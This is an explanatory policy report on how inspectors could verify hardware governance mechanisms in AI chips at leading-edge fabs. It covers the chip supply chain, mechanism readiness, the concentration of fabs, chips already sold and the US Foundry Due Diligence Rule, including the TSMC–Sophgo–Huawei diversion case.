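# Overseeing leading-edge chip fabs to verify governance mechanisms in AI chips

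## What a chip fab does and what an inspector would have to confirm

A fab is a plant that makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. The processors that train and run large AI models in data centres come from leading-edge fabs, which very few companies run. A leading-edge fab can make logic chips at the process generations these processors currently use. Under several proposals, a verifier (a regulator, a foreign state or an international body) would confirm at these fabs that each AI chip has a working governance mechanism. A governance mechanism is any feature built into a chip so that somebody can check or enforce rules on its location, use or licensing.

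No government or treaty body appears to oversee chip fabs to verify governance mechanisms in AI chips. Today there are only ordinary chip manufacturing and testing, security features that chip companies built for commercial customers, and export controls. The usual argument for going further is that export controls are weak. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that once a chip has gone abroad, neither the exporter nor the US Commerce Department can reliably tell who holds it. A mechanism inside the chip could fill part of that gap, provided that it is actually there and works.

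### From design file to finished chip

Nvidia's Blackwell, a data-centre processor introduced in March 2024, is a convenient chip to follow. It has 208 billion transistors, and TSMC makes it on a process called 4NP, according to Jon Peddie Research's *First Made in USA Blackwell Rolls Out*. TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, is a foundry, meaning it makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia designs and sells the chip but owns no fab.

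Nvidia's engineers first describe the circuits in software, then turn them into a layout, a file that specifies the shapes on every layer of the chip. They send the finished file to the foundry, a step called "tape-out". A new design usually takes years, but Nvidia releases new computing products every year by overlapping the development of successive generations.

The foundry then needs a set of masks, the plates used to transfer the pattern onto wafers layer by layer. Light blurs and bends at these scales, so the foundry first computes distorted mask shapes that will print as the intended ones. IT-Online reports that TSMC runs this step, called computational lithography, on Nvidia's processors. Masks can also change after the design is finished. TrendForce, a market-research firm, relayed a press report that Nvidia had altered the Blackwell masks without a new tape-out. The updated chip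 was due in late October, and mass production of the systems using it was due in December. An inspector who approved a design would therefore have to check later revisions too.

The next step is fabrication. Each blank wafer that enters production is a "wafer start", the usual unit of fab capacity. Machines deposit material on the wafer, print a pattern on it through a mask, etch it, and repeat the cycle for each layer. In October 2021, SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5* put the time for one wafer at about three months on TSMC's N5 process, a close relative of 4NP, and at considerably more on the newer N3. The figure is old, but it suggests that an inspector who watched a wafer enter production would wait months to see it finished.

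The finished wafer carries several dozen Blackwell-sized dies, each one chip's worth of patterned silicon. In wafer test, fine probes touch the contacts of each die to find the ones that work. The yield, or share of dies that work, can be low early in a product's life. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) records that low-yielding Blackwell material hurt the company's margins in the second quarter of fiscal 2025. Rejected dies matter to an inspector because someone who wanted to keep dies out of the records could plausibly label them as scrap.

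The dies then go to a packaging house, a plant that mounts them into finished chips and tests them. According to I-Connect007, an electronics trade site, one Blackwell chip contains two large compute dies and eight stacks of fast memory, which TSMC joins using a technique called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). Nvidia buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. After packaging, the complete chip goes through a final test, and contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet then assemble the chips onto boards and into servers. Nvidia says it does not assemble, test or package its own products.

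Companies publish little on how long mask-making, packaging and testing take. Each normally takes weeks, plus time in a queue, which can take longer than the work itself. Nvidia has at times faced lead times of more than twelve months for its supplies, far longer than a wafer spends in the fab.

These steps also happen in more than one place. Until 2025 TSMC made Blackwell only in Taiwan. It has since made Blackwell wafers in Arizona as well, which Nvidia celebrated in *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence*. But the Arizona plant had no CoWoS packaging line, so the wafers had to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging, as 3D InCites' *IFTLE 622 TSMC Chip and Package Activity in the U.S* (2025) had noted, citing a Reuters report on the plan. The American firm Amkor is building a packaging plant in Arizona, which I-Connect007 expected to open in 2027 or 2028. An inspector posted only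 at the Arizona fab would never see a finished chip and would miss some of the steps that decide whether a governance mechanism works, because those happen later, in another building and under another government.

Shipment is the only stage at which a state already requires AI chips to be inspected, at least in one narrow case. In February 2026 the US government licensed Nvidia to ship small amounts of its H200 processor to particular customers in China, on condition that the chips first be inspected in the United States. By the time of its annual report, Nvidia had earned nothing under that licence.

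### The mechanisms an inspector would look for

Most of the other mechanisms depend on attestation, a signed statement from a chip that proves its identity and which firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) it runs. The signature comes from the root of trust, a small protected part of the chip that holds its secret keys and checks the firmware before it runs.

Location reporting uses the same keys. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a signed reply. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because signals can't travel faster than light. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge being sent, it came from at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can make it seem nearer only if the key has left the chip.

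A licence check makes the chip's operation depend on a cryptographic licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. The licence runs out after a set time or amount of computation, and the chip then slows down or stops. Usage metering records operations, power use or data transfers so the owner can back up claims about, for example, the size of a training run.

Limits on links between chips are meant to restrict the large clusters that frontier training needs, in which thousands of processors exchange data at high speed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. One ties each chip to a fixed group and slows its traffic with chips outside the group. The other caps the number of connected chips, and only an authorised body can raise the cap.

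*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates how ready twenty mechanisms are for deployment on a four-step scale: "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" and "speculative". Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, so they are informed judgements rather than test results.

| Mechanism | What chips on sale already have | Ansari's rating of the governance version |
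|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Keys fused into Nvidia's H100 at manufacture, firmware signature checks, signed reports | Near-term if it builds on commercial features; requires R&D to resist a state |
| Location reporting | The attestation function that a software version could use | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Licence checks | Paid unlocking of features on some processors, such as Intel On Demand | Requires R&D |
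| Usage metering | Performance counters on the H100 | Requires R&D |
| Limits on links | Fast links within a group of chips, with no enforced limit | Speculative at chip level |

Attestation is in daily commercial use. Nvidia announced in August 2026 that Apple's Private Cloud Compute now runs on Nvidia processors with Confidential Computing, a feature set that includes attestation. But Apple wants the feature to work, whereas a governance mechanism may have to withstand a chip owner who wants to defeat it. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) says companies do not typically design such features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip, and estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make them that secure. Ansari cites a further four years for hardened chips to spread widely enough to matter.

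Some mechanisms need no new circuits. O'Gara and colleagues note that firmware or driver updates may be enough if the chip already has secure boot and a protected execution area. In that case, an inspector at the fab can confirm only the root of trust and the circuits around it, because the rule itself is added later as software.

### Installed and activated

A governance mechanism can be installed in a chip but enforce nothing because it hasn't been activated. "Installed" means that the mechanism's circuits are physically present and match the approved design that the verifier reviewed. "Activated" means that the mechanism has its keys and settings, is locked on, and cannot be bypassed through the test and debug modes that engineers use to find faults.

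The gap between the two can be deliberate. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, CNAS suggested that a government could mandate the features early and leave them unused until a threat called for them. Data centres would then fill with chips whose mechanisms are installed but dormant. The gap can also result from ordinary engineering. The H100's performance counters count operations, but they were designed for debugging and firmware can reach them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against anyone determined to cheat.

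Fabrication determines whether a chip contains the circuits for a governance mechanism, since nobody can add circuits to a die once the wafer is finished. Whether the mechanism is active depends on keys and settings that someone writes into the chip around the time of testing, often outside the fab, and a later firmware change may deactivate it. A verifier who certifies only the wafers can therefore confirm that the mechanism is installed, but learns almost nothing about whether it is active.

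### Four claims, four kinds of evidence

"This fab complies" is really a bundle of separate claims.

Engineers can determine whether the approved design contains the mechanism by reading and simulating the design file, and visiting the fab would not help. They would check whether the root of trust is present, whether the licence check controls circuits the chip needs to work, and whether any debug path bypasses that check. They would do this once for each design and again for each revision.

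To confirm that the chips made match the approved design, an inspector would compare the mask set with the approved file, then examine dies from the production line under a microscope or on a test bench. Close examination usually destroys the die, so the inspector has to work from samples. Even a flawless design review doesn't help if somebody swaps a mask or adds a hardware Trojan (a hidden malicious change to the circuits) after the review.

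The verifier needs evidence from individual working chips to show that the mechanism is activated. Two dies from the same wafer can look identical under any microscope but leave the packaging house with different keys and settings, so cutting one open would reveal little about the other. A live test is more informative. The verifier sends the chip a challenge, checks the signed reply, then withdraws the licence to see whether the chip stops. This leaves the chip intact, so a verifier could in principle test every unit, but the result only holds for the day of the test.

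Inspecting declared chips cannot confirm the remaining claim, that no chips are made outside the system. A declared fab could make more chips than it reports, or chips could come from an undeclared fab. The natural tool for detecting unreported output is a material balance, which compares the wafers that entered a plant with what left it, was scrapped or remains in stock. A chip register that records each AI chip's identifier, owner and location would continue the count after sale. Detecting undeclared fabs requires evidence from outside declared sites, such as sales of chipmaking machines, electricity use and satellite images.

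How many failures a verifier can tolerate depends on the mechanism. If a few chips slip through without location reporting, the verifier loses track of only those chips. Limits on links between clusters are more fragile. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a small number of compromised devices could pass averaged gradients (the corrections that training computes for a model) between clusters that are supposed to be separate. Those few devices could then undo the limit on many chips that work correctly.

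### A regulator at home and a rival abroad

All of this looks quite different depending on who is checking whom.

A domestic regulator has legal power to demand a firm's design files, enter its premises, question its staff and impose fines. The firm also has customers, shareholders and employees who might report cheating. Cheating here mostly means cutting costs or making forbidden sales. The regulator can reasonably start from the firm's test records and audit a fraction of them.

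For AI chips, though, even the domestic case involves other countries. The US can enforce its laws on Nvidia directly, but it would need some help from Taiwan to enforce them at a packaging line there. CNAS regards this as manageable because a few allied countries hold the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips, and only they would have to coordinate.

In an agreement between rival states, the party suspected of cheating may be the government hosting the fab. That government can order the fab's staff to keep quiet, forge production records, and have its intelligence service build a hardware Trojan that no commercial firm would have the patience or budget for. Documents from the host therefore prove little by themselves. The verifier has to choose the samples, keep custody of them, and use instruments it trusts.

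Sources disagree on how much protection against tampering the chips themselves need in that setting. O'Gara and colleagues call for anti-tamper protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. Ansari argues for a lower standard, tamper-evident hardware, on which interference leaves a visible trace. He compares this with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which aim to detect diversion of nuclear material. CNAS also thinks tamper evidence could be enough where inspectors can examine the chips from time to time. But tamper evidence is useful only if someone later checks the chips in the data centre, possibly on the rival's territory. If a treaty gives inspectors access only to fabs, it is safer to assume that the chips must meet the stricter standard.

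Inspectors could also be ready before chips contain much for them to inspect. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, and cites a judgement that inspecting fabs would take some further research but no fundamentally new technology. However, the mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would most need, including on-chip metering and hardware enforcement, are the least mature.

A state whose rival asks it to put foreign-approved circuits into its chips would also have reason to be suspicious. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a back door that let officials read private data. The state would want to examine the approved design as closely as the verifier does, to confirm that the mechanism does nothing beyond what the agreement allows.

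## Why fabs are easier to oversee than chip users

An AI chip spends a few months in production and then years in use. During those years its owner can rent it out, resell it or move it to another site. A government that wants to check AI chips can do so at the few plants that make them or at the many places that use them. Shavit (2023) made an early and detailed case for monitoring production in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*

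Shavit wanted to catch anyone who trained a large AI model in breach of agreed rules. Each chip would log traces of its own activity, and inspectors would read the logs of a random sample of chips. An owner could defeat this by doing the forbidden training on hidden chips and letting inspectors sample the rest. The scheme would also fail if chips had missing or faulty logging circuits. Shavit therefore proposed that a consortium of governments monitor the supply chain to count the chips and make sure that each has the right hardware. The monitoring would start at the fabs and follow wafers and dies through packaging to the first owner. If any went missing, whoever held them last would be held responsible.

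Later proposals call for tracking chip production more often than for inspecting fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight sets of measures for international AI agreements. Six would track chip production and seven would send inspectors to the sites that use the chips, but only three include fab inspections. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that inspectors could check whether a fab makes only authorised designs and stays within a limit on the number of chips. It also lists verifying that new chips have governance mechanisms built to specification.

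### Few plants, slow to build

Chipmakers label process generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Shavit wrote in 2023, citing a Wikipedia list, that fewer than two dozen fabs worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometres or below. That cut-off includes fabs that couldn't make a current data-centre chip, because the process TSMC uses for Blackwell is several generations newer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of fabs needed for AI chip production at fewer than 20. Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in 2026 of only a handful. These figures use different cut-offs, so the differences between them don't mean that fabs have closed. By any of these counts, there are few enough fabs for one inspectorate to cover.

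Even fewer companies run these plants. Ansari names three makers of logic chips below 7 nanometres as of 2023: TSMC, which dominates, Samsung and Intel. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic fabrication at 92 percent. That figure appears among 2025 market data but comes from a 2021 source. TSMC has since begun production in Arizona, so Taiwan's share is probably lower now.

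High costs and long construction times limit the number of leading-edge fabs. Each one costs well over ten billion dollars. In March 2025, TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion for six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. It announced the first of those fabs in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, about four and a half years later. Few companies can spend on that scale, and other governments get years of warning before an openly announced plant makes its first chip.

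New leading-edge fabs also use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest layers of their chips. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes these machines, and it delivers only a few dozen a year. Shavit suggested that governments could detect each other's new fabs by monitoring the supply of lithography equipment. Monitoring every kind of chipmaking machine would take much more work, because worldwide equipment billings reached a record $135 billion in 2025, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Industry Week In Review*. But monitoring EUV machines alone could miss some fabs, since Chinese fabs have made some advanced chips with older lithography machines.

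No one can move a fab's clean rooms, chemical supplies and hundreds of machines the night before an inspection, whereas a rack of chips fits on a truck. Every AI chip is also made in a fab, so inspectors at one fab can examine chips bound for many countries before any customer can tamper with them.

### Twenty million chips and their owners

There is much more to oversee once chips leave the fab. Using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch has identified the facilities that hold about three million of them, or 15 percent. It searched only for sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources, so a government with an intelligence service could find more.

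It is easier to trace who owns the chips than which buildings they are in. Epoch linked 15.7 million of the chips, or 78 percent, to a particular company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unidentified owners.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together had 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A domestic regulator who could accept partial coverage might reasonably begin by overseeing those five companies instead of the fabs.

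The remaining 29 percent is the problem for a treaty. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that all AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. By that figure, chips outside the five companies would equal over four million H100s. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Even at 100,000 chips each, four million would be enough for about forty training clusters. An inspector looking for one secret cluster would have to account for these chips, even though most of their owners have nothing to hide.

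Knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell you who uses it, either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier AI developers don't own the chips they train and run their models on. They rent them, as do many smaller customers, and the cloud company may be the only one that knows who is using a given chip on a given day. A mechanism built into a chip from the start stays there no matter who rents it.

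The advantage of checking production also grows over time. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same AI capability with less computing power, so a violator needs fewer chips and a smaller building. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that searches for hidden data centres will therefore eventually fail, because small ones look like ordinary buildings. They report that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, then combine it with others through distributed training, which spreads one training run over several sites.

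Tracking chips from the fab is more reliable, because inspectors count every chip regardless of the size of the cluster it joins. However, stealing enough chips in transit becomes easier as the number needed falls. Koopmanschap and Barten assessed only technical feasibility, not the many legal, commercial and sovereignty objections a foundry would have to admitting foreign inspectors.

### Other narrow points in the supply chain

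Several other steps in making a chip are as concentrated as fabrication. Akimitsu compares them using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to measure how few firms control a market. For firms with market shares s₁, s₂ and so on, the index is 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + …), so a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. TSMC's 90 percent share of CoWoS packaging, for example, gives 10,000 × 0.9² = 8,100, equivalent to 1.2 firms. The table applies the same conversion to Akimitsu's other figures.

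| Point of oversight | Largest share | Equivalent equal-sized firms | What an inspector could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | 1.0 | Who is adding fab capacity |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC, 90% | 1.2 | How many chips are finished |
| AI chip supply | One company, 86% | At most 1.4 | What the approved design contains |
| High-bandwidth memory | One company, about 57% | 2.4 | Roughly how many chips the supply allows |
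| Leading-edge fabs | Taiwan, 92% (2021 source) | No figure by firm | Whether dies contain the mechanism, and how many exist |
| Cloud services | Three companies, 63% | 7.1 | Where chips are and who rents them |

The cloud figures measure revenue, which Akimitsu uses as a stand-in for installed computing power. The contrast is still large, with CoWoS packaging about six times as concentrated as the cloud market, and the cloud figures leave out companies that run chips only for themselves.

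The chip supply chain is most concentrated at ASML, which makes the lithography machines that fabs use. Refusing to sell a machine can stop a new fab from opening, but an inspector at ASML would learn nothing about individual chips, such as whether an existing fab has left the licence check out of a batch.

Memory deliveries could provide a useful cross-check on the number of chips produced. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, and each Blackwell uses eight stacks of it, so their deliveries would limit how many Blackwells anyone could assemble. But other AI chips use different amounts of memory, and memory makers never handle the compute dies that would contain most governance mechanisms.

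Chip designers know what a chip is supposed to contain, but they can't prove what the foundry built. Nvidia designs most AI chips, but its dominance may not last. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, a rival type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI. TSMC makes those chips as well, so an inspector at its fabs would see both Nvidia's chips and TPUs.

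The packaging house is the next-best place to inspect after the fab. Shavit considered the steps after fabrication less concentrated than the fabs. That is true of ordinary packaging but not of CoWoS, to which Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. Packaging is also closer to the point where someone writes keys and settings into the chip. However, an inspector who started there would have to rely on the fab's own count of good dies, and would miss any that never arrived.

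For that reason, monitoring several points in the supply chain makes more sense than choosing one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests monitoring memory production, logic die fabrication and every later step, including packaging, testing and server assembly. It would also monitor key inputs such as EUV machines.

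### Chips already sold

Fab oversight can't add circuits to chips that have already been made. Shavit acknowledged this in 2023, when companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Governments might be unable to upgrade those chips or even find them. The stock of AI chips has since grown to some 20 million.

Growth also shrinks old chips' share of the world's AI computing power. Suppose that once a rule takes effect, every new chip carries a working mechanism. If total computing power grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years it will be gᵗ times what it was when the rule took effect. The old chips will supply at most 1/gᵗ of that total, and less as they fail or their owners retire them.

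Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. When sales grow steadily, the total stock of chips eventually grows at the same rate. The actual stock has probably grown faster, because sales rose about sixfold in 2023, by Epoch AI's estimate, so older chips make up less of the total than steady growth would imply. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that total capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing by a factor of 3.3 a year.

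The table gives the largest share that chips without the mechanism could have at each rate. Its last row assumes that sales grew 2.5-fold a year for a long time, then stayed level from the day the rule took effect. Each later year then adds about 92 percent of the original stock, so after t years the old chips' share is at most 1/(1 + 0.92t).

| Growth after the rule takes effect | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
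|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total grows 3.3 times a year | 30% | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| Total grows 2.5 times a year | 40% | 16% | 6% | 3% |
| Sales stay level | 52% | 35% | 27% | 21% |

With growth of 2.5 times a year, old chips would fall below a tenth of the total after about two and a half years. If sales stayed flat, this would take almost ten years. Growth could slow. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown in its sales data, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. It also notes that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, which makes it hard for spending to speed up much further.

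A small share can still be a lot of computing power. If the total grows by a factor of 2.5 each year from January 2026, a rule that takes effect in January 2029 would exempt the equivalent of more than 230 million H100s. Each further year of delay would multiply that by 2.5.

Those exempt chips could also train more capable models each year, because the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability keeps falling. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that it falls about threefold each year, and Barnett reports estimates as high as sixtyfold. The exempt chips' shrinking share is therefore reassuring if the aim is to control the very largest training runs, which need ever more chips, but much less so if the aim is to stop anyone from ever reaching a fixed level of capability.

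Governments would have to deal with chips already sold wherever they are. Scher and Thiergart suggest that owners declare these chips and that inspectors count them and install cameras. Another option is to attach a separate secure processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, which Scher and Thiergart expect to need one to three years of preparation. Fab oversight would at least help keep new chips from going untracked. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if no new chips escape tracking, inspectors need to look for hidden ones only when a country joins the agreement. Barnett judges that tracking new production would be considerably easier than tracking chips already sold.

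### Power over everyone else

The same concentration gives a few governments power over everyone else's chips. Nearly all the companies in the table above are based in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands. If those governments agreed to require location reporting or a remote off-switch, a buyer in Brazil or India would have to accept it or go without the best chips.

Ansari expects importing countries to resist the mechanism, especially if it allows someone to disable a chip from abroad, and thinks engineering alone can't remove this objection. One proposal would require several governments to approve certain training runs so that no single state controls the mechanism, but nobody has implemented a detailed design.

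Inspection would also reveal information unrelated to compliance. Akimitsu cites the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who distinguish two advantages that a state gains from controlling a hub in a global network. It can cut rivals off, and it can watch what passes through. A fab inspectorate that knew every customer's orders would let its members watch the chip trade even if they never cut anyone off. Sharing the inspectorate's staff and records with importing countries would reduce that problem but expose more trade secrets.

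Countries outside the group also have leverage. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chipmaking. It began requiring export licenses for gallium in 2023 and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. China might well respond similarly to a chip rule it regarded as hostile.

### How long the concentration may last

Ansari argues that governments may lose the chance to require these mechanisms before the mechanisms are ready. Manufacturing would stay concentrated enough to make a mandate workable until around 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and around 2036 in an optimistic one. The mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy. If work began in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, they would be in widespread use between late 2031 and 2034. The fastest programme would finish just before the pessimistic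 date, and the slowest about two years after it.

If computing power keeps growing 2.5 times a year, the replacement calculation puts compliant chips at nine-tenths of the total in two and a half years rather than four. Scher and Thiergart similarly allow two to five years for chips with stronger security to be introduced and make up most of the stock. Under either estimate, there isn't time to negotiate a treaty before starting the engineering work.

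Ansari's window also combines different developments. Distributed training and more efficient methods could make controlling chips less useful even if TSMC kept its position. Fab oversight in particular depends on whether new plants will spread production to places inspectors can't reach, and so far most of them don't.

TSMC's Arizona fabs add no new company for inspectors to deal with, and they bring more production under US law. In Japan, the state-backed company Rapidus aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips from 2027. If it succeeds, inspectors will have another company to oversee, but it will be in a country allied with the United States. Elon Musk's companies Tesla, SpaceX and xAI are pursuing a more ambitious American plan, Terafab, with Intel. Semiconductor Engineering reports a target of one terawatt of computing hardware a year. That is about a hundred times the power needs of all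 AI chips in January 2026, which The Decoder put at just over 10 gigawatts. Terafab is still only an ambition, so it does not yet change the list of leading-edge fabs.

China matters far more to Ansari's argument. It already makes AI chips, and Epoch AI includes Huawei's Ascend line in its sales data. Assessments of how far China lags differ widely. Ansari cites one in which Chinese chipmaking is generations behind in areas such as EUV lithography, and another in which Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs.

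Progress in Chinese chipmaking would weaken the power of the United States and its partners to impose a mechanism on Chinese users before it weakened the ability to inspect fabs. They can impose a mechanism only while those users want chips that China can't make. Inspecting fabs, including those in China, would still be practical if China signed an inspection agreement and the number of advanced fabs stayed small. Barnett thinks a new way of making AI chips without huge fabs is unlikely in the near term, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

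A mandate could also speed up the loss of the concentrated chip production it relies on. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls accelerate a rival's own chip development. A compulsory off-switch under foreign control would give importing states a similar reason to build their own fabs. Government policy is also inconsistent about whether to keep production concentrated. Barnett sees the concentration as an asset to preserve for oversight, while Akimitsu sees it as a strategic weakness that industrial policy can reduce. The subsidies for new fabs in the United States and Japan follow Akimitsu's view.

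A treaty would have to settle which members may build more fabs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that a country might join, build up its own AI chip industry under inspection, and then withdraw with fabs that could keep producing chips for many years.

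## Which rules already bind fabs and what a new mandate would require

No law appears to require a fab to check that AI chips contain a governance mechanism. But US export controls require foundries to find out what kind of chip they are making and for whom. They also apply to plants in Taiwan and South Korea, so they are the closest thing to a fab mandate now in force.

### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

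The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule in January 2025. Its formal title is *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send chips above certain performance thresholds to China. Foundries found this hard to apply, because the thresholds concern the finished chip, which a foundry doesn't design and often doesn't package. In 2023 BIS told them to be suspicious of any chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but it later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the thresholds. A customer could also order dies just under the limit and pay another company to combine them into a more powerful chip. Foundries couldn't rely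 on checking design files either, because it is hard to judge a chip's performance from its file, and BIS understood that some contracts could prohibit foundries from analysing their customers' files.

The 2025 rule therefore requires a foundry or packaging house to presume that a logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip if it was made on a 16/14-nanometre or newer process, or with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in newer processes. This presumption covers a huge range of products, including phone processors. The company needs an export licence unless it can rebut the presumption.

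One way for a foundry to rebut the presumption that a chip is export-controlled is to rely on an approved designer's own statement of how powerful the chip is. BIS's initial list of approved designers has 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google's parent, Alphabet. Approval doesn't exempt a designer's chips from export controls, so Nvidia still needs a licence to sell a controlled chip to China.

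A company outside the list can count as an "authorised" designer if it is based in Taiwan or a country that BIS considers low-risk. It must not have a parent company in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. It must also agree to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.

The other ways depend on who packages the chip. A foundry that packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, can attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Any of the 24 approved packaging houses can attest to the same for chips it packages. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

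Nobody has to count transistors to apply this test. BIS uses an approximation:

transistor count of a die = transistors per square millimetre that the process can make × area of the die

The foundry knows the transistor density of its process and the area of the die without opening the design file. If a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, a 200-square-millimetre die counts as 20 billion transistors, which is under the 30-billion limit. Two of these dies in one package count as 40 billion, which is over it. The foundry would count only 20 billion unless the packaging house told it about the second die, which is why BIS vets packaging houses. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, nearly seven times the limit.

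Foundries must also report to BIS every quarter on the controlled chips they make for authorised designers. Each report lists the designer, the products and the quantity sold, and includes a vetting form with questions about the customer, such as whether a freight company appears as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. If an answer raises a concern, the foundry must resolve it before going ahead. BIS placed the reporting duty on foundries partly because so few of them can make these chips, and researchers give the same reason for putting inspectors in foundries.

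BIS can't learn from these reports how many AI chips the world makes, because foundries need not file them for approved designers, including Nvidia, which supplies most AI chips. The rule doesn't put inspectors in fabs, though the committee that approves designers and packaging houses can consider whether a site visit is needed before approval. Nor does the rule require anyone to check what a chip's circuits do, apart from how powerful the chip is.

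### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

The rule responds to a case in which TSMC made AI chip dies that ended up with the Chinese company Huawei. The United States had barred Huawei from obtaining such dies since 2020. In October 2024, TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC-made die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip.

The order had come from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which presented the dies as its own product and then diverted them to Huawei. In a letter to BIS, the House Select Committee on China (2026) put the order at roughly $500 million of wafers and millions of dies, based on estimates by SemiAnalysis. No court or regulator appears to have confirmed those figures.

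TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo as soon as the discovery became public, according to Tweakers, a Dutch technology site relaying a Reuters report. The US government later blacklisted Sophgo. Reuters also reported that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more, which is consistent with US export law, under which fines can reach twice the value of the transactions. The penalty was still a possibility in August 2026, when the committee wrote its letter.

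TSMC had the layout of every layer of these dies, which it needed to make them, but it had no reliable way to learn who would use them. Someone discovered Huawei's use of the dies by opening a finished product, and by then Huawei already had its supply.

The 2025 rule would probably have stopped the order if Sophgo had placed it in the same way. A company based in China can't be an approved or authorised designer, so TSMC would have needed a licence unless it or an approved packaging house attested to a low transistor count. A front company in Taiwan with a hidden Chinese owner would be harder to catch, because it could qualify on paper as an authorised designer and TSMC would have to discover the real owner through its own vetting.

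A governance mandate would face the same kind of deception. A customer who wanted AI chips without a licence check could describe them to the foundry as video processors or networking chips, which the mandate wouldn't cover. The foundry would then make exactly what the customer ordered, so anyone who compared the dies with the submitted design would find nothing wrong.

### Whether the rule was still in force

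For much of 2025 and 2026, it was unclear how far foundries had to follow the foundry rule. BIS had issued it alongside the AI Diffusion Rule, which set licence requirements for AI chip exports worldwide. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The foundry rule presumed that advanced chips were controlled, but the worldwide licence requirement that gave this presumption force had first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule. A foundry could therefore argue that it still had to presume a chip was controlled but no longer needed a licence to ship it to a designer outside China.

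BIS continued to run the scheme. The original rule let designers in low-risk countries keep their authorised status until 13 April 2026 without applying for approval. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026. A designer that applies by then can remain authorised for another 180 days while BIS considers the application. In August the House Select Committee on China nevertheless asked BIS to state plainly that the rule applied. The committee believed that TSMC and other foundries had complied, but feared that one of them might adopt the looser reading.

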